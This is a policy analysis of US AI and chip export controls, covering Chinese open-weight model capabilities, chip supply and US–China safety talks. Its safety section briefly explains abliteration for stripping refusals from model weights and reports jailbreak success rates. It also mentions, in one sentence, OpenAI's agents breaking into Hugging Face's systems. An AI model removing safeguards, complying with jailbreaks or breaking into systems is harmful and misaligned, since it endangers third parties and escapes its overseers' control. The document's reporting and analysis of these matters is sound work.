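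Companies could respond sooner and more cheaply. Bracy quotes a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who advised firms to plan for the sudden loss of an AI model as they would for other business interruptions. A bank that keeps a second model ready has less to lose from the next cut-off. If that model comes from another American company, it protects the bank against an order like the one in June, which named a single company. It does much less to protect the bank against a change in national policy, because an order covering every American company would cut off both models.

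### Would a second threat work?

Supporters of the order could argue that it made future American threats more believable. Foreign governments now know that Washington can withdraw a model within hours and is willing to do so even to close allies. Before June, they could reasonably have assumed that the damage to an American company would deter officials.

The quick reversal weakens this argument. Rozenshtein predicted in the first days that the government would want to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A foreign government that noticed this might wait out the next cut-off. The order also ended once Anthropic had satisfied Washington, so a foreign government cannot infer from it whether its own concessions would be rewarded.

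The cut-off was too short, and the models too new, to show how a government would behave if it had built public services on an American model and then lost it. Anthropic's older models were still available throughout, so most customers could return to the models they had used the week before. A ban of several months on every leading American model would be a much stronger test of how much allies would concede and how long American companies would tolerate losing their foreign customers.

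## Can other countries replace the AI that is withheld?

Chinese AI models are roughly four to eight months behind American ones and can do most of what they do, so a company that loses access to Claude or GPT can switch fairly quickly. But other countries cannot yet replace American chips in large numbers, so the company will probably run the replacement model on Nvidia hardware.

Much of the dispute over export controls depends on how good the alternatives are, because leverage falls as they improve. Suppose an American model is worth 100 to a foreign government and the best alternative is worth 40, so that B in the model from the first section is 60. If complying raises the government's chance of supply by 0.8, Washington has leverage of 48. If the alternative improves to 80, leverage falls to 16, and the government would refuse a safety demand that leaves it worse off by 30.

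### How far behind are the alternatives?

The main alternatives are open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases.

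Using an index that combines many tests, the research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a wider gap. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 equaled GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability.

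*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills alone. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also covers cyber skills.

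| Estimate | Models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
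| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, partly because it used unpublished tests. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent of a well-known public set of programming problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81 percent, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests could overstate the gap, because some companies that host open-weight models may run them badly.

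The way researchers combine the tests matters too. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 percent of the time. CAISI estimates the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then finds when an American model first had the same θ. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and abstract reasoning. The model scored 97 percent on one mathematics test but only 46 percent on an abstract reasoning test where GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. An index that gave more weight to mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

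A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb (2026), shows that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a popular index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60.

The difference is largest on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's newest model on a simulated 32-step attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

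Whether these models are a good substitute therefore depends on the buyer. A bank defending itself against the newest attacks would lose a lot by falling six months behind. A ministry that uses AI to summarize documents might hardly notice the lag, and would probably save money. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

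It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate fell. Chinese developers may also depend on American models to keep up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness on hard cyber tasks may come from distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If distillation is important to Chinese developers' progress, cutting off access to American models could slow the development of substitutes.

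### Who uses Chinese models?

People often cite two figures as evidence that the world is switching to Chinese AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. National Law Review reports that Qwen is the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models (models adapted from existing ones) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

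Neither figure is a market share. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many different models through one account. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. It also counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, so cheap models have a larger share than they would if it counted spending. If Chinese models had 61 percent of the tokens and cost a tenth as much per token as the others, they would receive only about 14 percent of the spending.

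The Hugging Face figure counts how many models people make, whether or not anyone uses them, and one hobbyist can upload a dozen. It also leaves out closed models almost by definition, since nobody outside the company can download and adapt the weights. Both figures still show that many developers find Chinese models good enough to work with, and the outside option depends on that.

Countries that want to avoid both superpowers have far fewer choices. According to National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop frontier AI. In 2025, American organizations released 59 notable models and Chinese organizations released 35. No other country released more than eight. The French company Mistral makes strong open-weight models, but they are not at the frontier. After the June 2026 cut-off, several European politicians called for independence,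 but Key points out that high energy costs make AI infrastructure expensive in Britain.

Many "sovereign" models are adaptations of American or Chinese ones. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2 Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model, and more than a third of the sovereign projects that start from an open-weight model use an American one. Once a government has downloaded a model from either country, it can keep using that model even if it is cut off from new ones.

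### Where would the chips come from?

A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and here the alternatives are much weaker. CAISI itself ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Output has probably grown since. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. That is about three times Kessler's maximum for Huawei's 2025 output, and the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip. CNA also says that Chinese alternatives do not yet match some of the H200's capabilities.

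A third country that Washington refused to supply with chips would have to compete with China's own companies for a small supply of weaker ones. American leverage from chips should therefore last longer than leverage from models. But a country needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one, so a government that only wants to use AI may already have enough.

### Did denial make China more self-sufficient?

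Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American controls produced the competition they were meant to prevent. Three years of tightening restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools did not create a lasting gap, they write, and may have pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient set of AI products, which they then gave away. Their most interesting evidence is that when Washington relaxed the controls, Chinese officials tried to create demand for Chinese chips by discouraging companies from buying the H200, even though it was better than anything made in China.

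Later events support this account of Beijing's policy. CNA reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but that Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run the models on Chinese chips. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. In *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

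Washington had also given Beijing reason not to rely on American supply. In April 2025 it indefinitely stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip, and in July it allowed them again. In the model, reversals like this lower p.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for replacing foreign components. Beijing might well have discouraged H200 purchases even if Washington had never imposed controls.

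Their other reply is that the controls still hold Chinese developers back. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allowed. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue the following year, which suggests that Chinese companies were renting many chips abroad. They would be unlikely to pay such prices, order weaker cards or rent abroad if Huawei's chips were just as good and easy to buy.

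But Beijing caused some of the shortage. It could have eased the shortage of H200s by letting in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so the H200's high price is poor evidence that American controls were working. The shortage of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is better evidence, because Washington does not allow their sale to China. Servers with those chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate how much the June 2026 order contributed. They list several models released within days of it, including one from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, one that a Japanese company advertised as free of export control risk, and GLM-5.2, and write that "None of this was coincidence." The order may have shaped the advertising, but a model as capable as GLM-5.2 takes months to build, so the order cannot have caused anyone to build one. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably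 came before the order too.

Better evidence could separate the effect of denial from what would have happened anyway:

- **Controlled and uncontrolled chips:** Chinese companies could still import many older kinds of chip after 2022. If denial drove substitution, Chinese suppliers should have gained market share faster in the restricted kinds than their earlier progress would suggest, and the older kinds should show no such change. If Beijing's plans drove it, both should have followed their earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because advanced chips are much harder to make.
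- **American users of Chinese models:** Export controls do not normally stop Americans from using American models. If Americans have taken up Chinese models as quickly as foreigners have, low prices are a better explanation than fear of a cut-off.
- **A long period of steady supply:** If Washington allowed H200 sales for several years without changing the terms and Beijing still limited imports, past denial would look less important. The reversals since 2025 have made this impossible to test so far.

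The controls probably sped up Chinese chipmaking to some extent, because Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to order from Huawei, and those orders fund better chips. There is less reason to think they sped up Chinese model development, since Chinese developers already had strong reasons to compete with American ones and a shortage of computing power makes that harder. Whatever reduced China's dependence on American suppliers, relaxing the controls in 2026 did not restore it to its level before 2022. An exporter that has pushed a rival toward self-sufficiency may not be able to reverse this by offering to sell again.

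### What happens to safety when buyers switch?

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and repair its safeguards, but it can do neither once people run the model on their own computers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets almost anyone use, change and resell it. A stricter license would add little protection, since someone would have to discover each violation and take the violator to court, and copies would keep circulating.

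Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards, for example through abliteration, which means finding the pattern inside the model that produces refusals and suppressing it.

Beijing cannot withdraw a Chinese model that someone has already downloaded. So a country that switches from Claude to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 reduces Washington's leverage without giving China the same kind, although Chinese companies could withhold their next models. The country's own government can still regulate the businesses that run the model, and the data centers that host those businesses can also set rules for them.

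The safeguards in Chinese open-weight models are also weaker from the start, though they vary by model. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's 2026 tests. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking AI agents worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either.

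The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber work and potentially dangerous biology set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI may have seen more refusals than SaferAI did from GLM-5.2 because the wording of its 30 requests made their harmful purpose obvious.

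Closed models also have serious weaknesses. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But their makers, xAI and Google, can fix the versions they host. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which returned on July 1 with a new classifier for every user.

The developers' own safety testing is harder to compare, because Z.ai has published so little. It reported no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or cyber abilities, and it published no safety framework, a document that explains which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Britain's AISI helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch. But America's CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, when no fix could reach every downloaded copy. The timing was better for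 Kimi K3, which Moonshot first offered as a hosted service. Both institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

The Chinese government requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had met these requirements by the end of 2025. But Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, notes that the rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

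Open-weight models already pose a considerable danger. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and build working attacks from them for roughly $1,000 each. Such models are also useful for defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and AISI uses open-weight models for safety research that requires access to the weights.

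American export policy toward ordinary buyers probably has little direct effect on deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download GLM-5.3 whether or not British hospitals have access to Claude. But a hospital that switches to a downloadable model because it fears a cut-off will have to monitor that model and replace it when someone finds a fault, work that Anthropic or OpenAI would otherwise have done. A large hospital group may manage this, but a small clinic could run an outdated and vulnerable model for years.

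## Do export controls on a rival help or hinder safety cooperation with it?

The United States has not won any publicly known safety commitment from China through its chip controls. When Washington eased them in 2025 and 2026, it asked for money, minerals and trade terms. The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI risks, although the talks have produced little that outsiders can check. Whether the controls make AI safer in some other way depends mostly on what American developers do with their lead.

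### Why a rival has little reason to comply

A Chinese developer cannot hope to get more chips by behaving carefully, as a nonaligned country such as Malaysia can, because Washington objects to China having the most powerful AI at all. Even if the developer were careful, building better models would only strengthen the case for denying it chips.

Washington can have less leverage over China than over Malaysia even if China wants the chips more. In the model from the first section, suppose the chips are worth 300 to China and 100 to Malaysia, and complying raises China's chance of supply from 5 to 10 percent and Malaysia's from 10 to 90 percent. Washington then has leverage of 15 over China and 80 over Malaysia.

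Export controls may also make it riskier for a rival to accept safety demands. Inspectors who checked how a Chinese company tests its models could learn how good the models are and how many chips the company has. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

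A rival can still fear losing the access it has, though. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", which gave Xi Jinping a reason to welcome President Trump warmly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Washington may therefore have more leverage from restrictions it has not yet imposed than from those already in force, if Beijing believes concessions would prevent new ones. The remote access rule probably weakened that belief. VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule two days before Trump landed, and that the Chinese foreign ministry said the next day that the rule broke understandings between the two countries.

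### A lead to spend on caution

The best safety argument for controls holds even if China agrees to nothing. A country with a lead has time to pause and test its models. RAND notes that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the top companies speeds up. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that even imperfect controls can delay China's frontier AI. Controls may also limit how many developers reach the frontier, which would leave fewer places where a serious accident could start.

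For example, suppose the United States leads by seven months and would lead by four without controls. If American developers want to stay at least three months ahead, the controls let them spend four months on extra testing instead of one.

Nothing requires American companies to use their lead over Chinese developers for safety testing. FDD would use the time to expand the supply of components from allies, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI faster, none of which is testing. A seven-month lead also doesn't help Anthropic slow down if OpenAI is only weeks behind. Without a law requiring both companies to test before release, they will probably use much of the lead to compete with each other.

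Critics also doubt that the lead will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling undermines the controls and that developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms. It proposes adding limits on who can use advanced models and for what. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the controls in January 2023 because he thought they could create a big American lead, but he has since told The Wire China that they failed. Even a temporary lead could be valuable if dangerous capabilities appear while it lasts, but only if someone uses it to prepare.

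### What Washington asked for when it eased the controls

Another argument is that Washington could trade looser controls for safety measures. China wants better chips, and Washington might want incident reports or safety tests in return. On this view, lifting the controls before reaching a deal would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to disarm before signing an arms treaty. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described a broader version, in which Washington would use chip exports as leverage in deals between governments.

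Trading chips for concessions conflicts with preserving the lead, since every advanced chip sold to China shortens it. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also raises a legal objection. American law reserves export controls for genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims, and CSIS says that governments historically never treated them as something to bargain with. A promise to buy soybeans doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to sell. A safety commitment is easier to defend, because it could reduce the danger that justified the control.

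The public record contains no such exchange.

| Date | What Washington eased | What it sought or received |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restrictions on chip design software, imposed in May | Shipments of Chinese rare earths |
| July–August 2025 | A ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip, imposed in April | Rare earth magnets, then 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales |
| November 2025 | A September rule extending trade restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, suspended for a year | A pause in new Chinese controls on rare earths |
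| January 2026 | The ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip | A 25 percent charge, priority for American customers and checks against diversion |

China had leverage of its own. The United States depends on Chinese rare earths, and Beijing expanded its controls on them after the American rule of September 2025. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* gives Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan's explanation of this response, which many in Washington considered disproportionate. By November, each government was mostly using its concessions to get relief from the other's restrictions. American negotiators would have had to weigh any demand for safety testing against the need to secure magnets for American carmakers.

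Nvidia also strongly influenced the H20 decision. According to Phenomenal World (2025), it took personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, to persuade Trump to drop the ban. Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. If Beijing can count on an American company to lobby for its chip supply, it has less reason to offer anything in return.

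Washington does not appear to have asked China to trade safety measures for chips, so none of this shows that China would refuse. Such a trade would be hard to start with the H200, though, because Beijing is already limiting purchases of it, and Washington won't sell the newer Blackwell chips that Chinese companies want. Trump said on November 20 that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the model, B is small for the H200, and p is close to zero for Blackwell.

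A narrower offer might work better. Washington could license the sale of a limited number of newer chips to Chinese companies that publish a safety framework and let outsiders test each model before they release its weights. Testers could check both conditions without entering a Chinese data center. Beijing might forbid companies to accept, and people who want to preserve the American lead would object. But the offer would at least give Chinese developers a reason to change their safety practice.

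### Should anyone call the controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian's post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* objects to that label. According to a published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she argues that Americans who equate the two hurt the cause of safety in China and make it harder to work with Chinese counterparts. She describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it.

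Her worry is understandable, because a Chinese engineer who first hears of "AI safety" as a reason to keep chips out of China may see requests for testing and incident reports as part of the same campaign. Chinese colleagues who support those requests could then seem to be helping a foreign government. In the United States, the causes of AI safety and chip controls do overlap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes American policy, says that people concerned with AI alignment first popularized the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint.

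The reply agrees that Americans should not expect Chinese support for controls, because controls affect who will hold powerful AI as well as how many people will. But it argues that they still reduce existential risk. Different organizations can also handle controls and cooperation, with the US government and RAND working on controls while groups such as METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. The reply compares this with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety, and ranks controls without cooperation above cooperation without controls.

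Part of the dispute is over what to call the controls. Chip controls are a nonproliferation measure, and they can lower risk without changing how anyone tests a model. Supporters could answer much of Qian's complaint by calling them that, without weakening the policy. The reply's author would instead widen "AI safety" to include human rights abuses, and hopes that controls will hinder authoritarian regimes. A Chinese official could fairly take that as confirmation that the "AI safety" label has a political purpose.

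The author concedes that stopping Chinese companies from building frontier models needlessly hampers cooperation, and suggests refusing to sell China chips but letting its companies rent computing power under monitoring. The November 2026 rule did the opposite, restricting rentals while H200 sales remained legal. That may have reduced safety somewhat, since a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can interrupt a dangerous training run.

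Some evidence suggests that restrictions have damaged safety work. In March 2025 the United States blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which a year earlier had hosted Chinese and Western scientists for talks on limits that AI systems should never cross. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make joint work on AI risks harder. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that the cycle of restrictions could undermine the official dialogue, and sees contradictions in both governments' policies.

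AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) found less hostility than Qian's argument might suggest. It examined 61 Chinese sources discussing four Western essays on advanced AI, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a prominent supporter of chip controls. The sources were neutral toward the essays in 85 percent of cases, and one described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". But only 43 percent mentioned US-Chinese competition, and the figure for Amodei's essay was 18 percent. Many readers therefore saw his warnings about AI without his hostility to the Chinese government. The study shows that Chinese readers take Western safety ideas seriously, but leaves open how they react when someone presents export controls as one of those ideas.

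### The dialogue of 2026

At the first official US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American export controls. The two governments held no second round under President Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments resumed talks on AI in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, with the next exchange due by the end of November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, although the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the same package covered investment,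 rare earth shortages and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The governments announced no change to chip controls as part of it.

In a speech on the plans for November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports he was due to discuss this in Shenzhen with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Export controls were not among the planned topics, although Bessent also intended to raise the Nvidia spying scandal, which involved a company accused of diverting chips to China.

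Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump then announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. By November 28, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

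The incident channel may prove more useful, but it is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials have not said who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country as a likely trigger.

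These agreements are some evidence against the claim that controls prevent cooperation, especially since the November one came three days after a major new restriction. But both governments had their own reasons to want a warning channel and human control of weapons, and promising them required little of either government. Sharing test methods would be harder, because it needs the kind of trust that Ding found important between nuclear rivals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He attributes this to competition, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If he is right, lifting the controls might not change much.

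### Did the controls change Chinese safety rules?

China has adopted a number of AI safety measures since the first chip controls of October 2022.

| Date | Chinese measure | American restrictions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules for public generative AI services took effect | No major change |
| November 2023 | China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | Tighter chip controls in October |
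| May 2024 | China issued a statement on AI governance with France and held AI talks with the United States | No major change |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary safety pledge | Tighter chip controls that month |
| February 2025 | Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | The Diffusion Rule in January |
| March 2025 | The internet regulator released AI safety standards | The Beijing Academy blacklisted that month |
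| September 2026 | China agreed to an incident channel | No major change |
| November 2026 | China agreed to human involvement in major military AI decisions | The remote access rule that week |

Five of the eight steps came within about a month of a new American restriction. This is weak evidence that the restrictions prompted them, because Washington added restrictions so often that many Chinese measures would have followed one by chance. Some of the steps also have more direct explanations. Regulators wrote the 2023 rules after ChatGPT set off a rush of Chinese chatbots. The March 2025 standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The new association launched at an international summit in Paris, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says that its founders presented it as China's counterpart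 to institutes abroad. A wish to be represented in international discussions explains the launch better than a wish to obtain chips does.

The controls also did not stop Chinese researchers from working on safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, and found that their quality had risen substantially. The controls had been in force for about a year when that period began.

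Some official measures also have aims that few Western safety researchers share. The 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the China Media Project argues that important parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

The controls could still affect Chinese safety practice indirectly. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that the controls strengthen China's system for acquiring AI capabilities by deepening companies' dependence on scarce resources. If that dependence ties developers more closely to the state, it will be easier for Beijing to impose safety rules on them, but also to make them put national self-sufficiency first. A company short of chips may be tempted to use its computing power for training rather than testing. There is no good evidence yet on how large either effect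 is.
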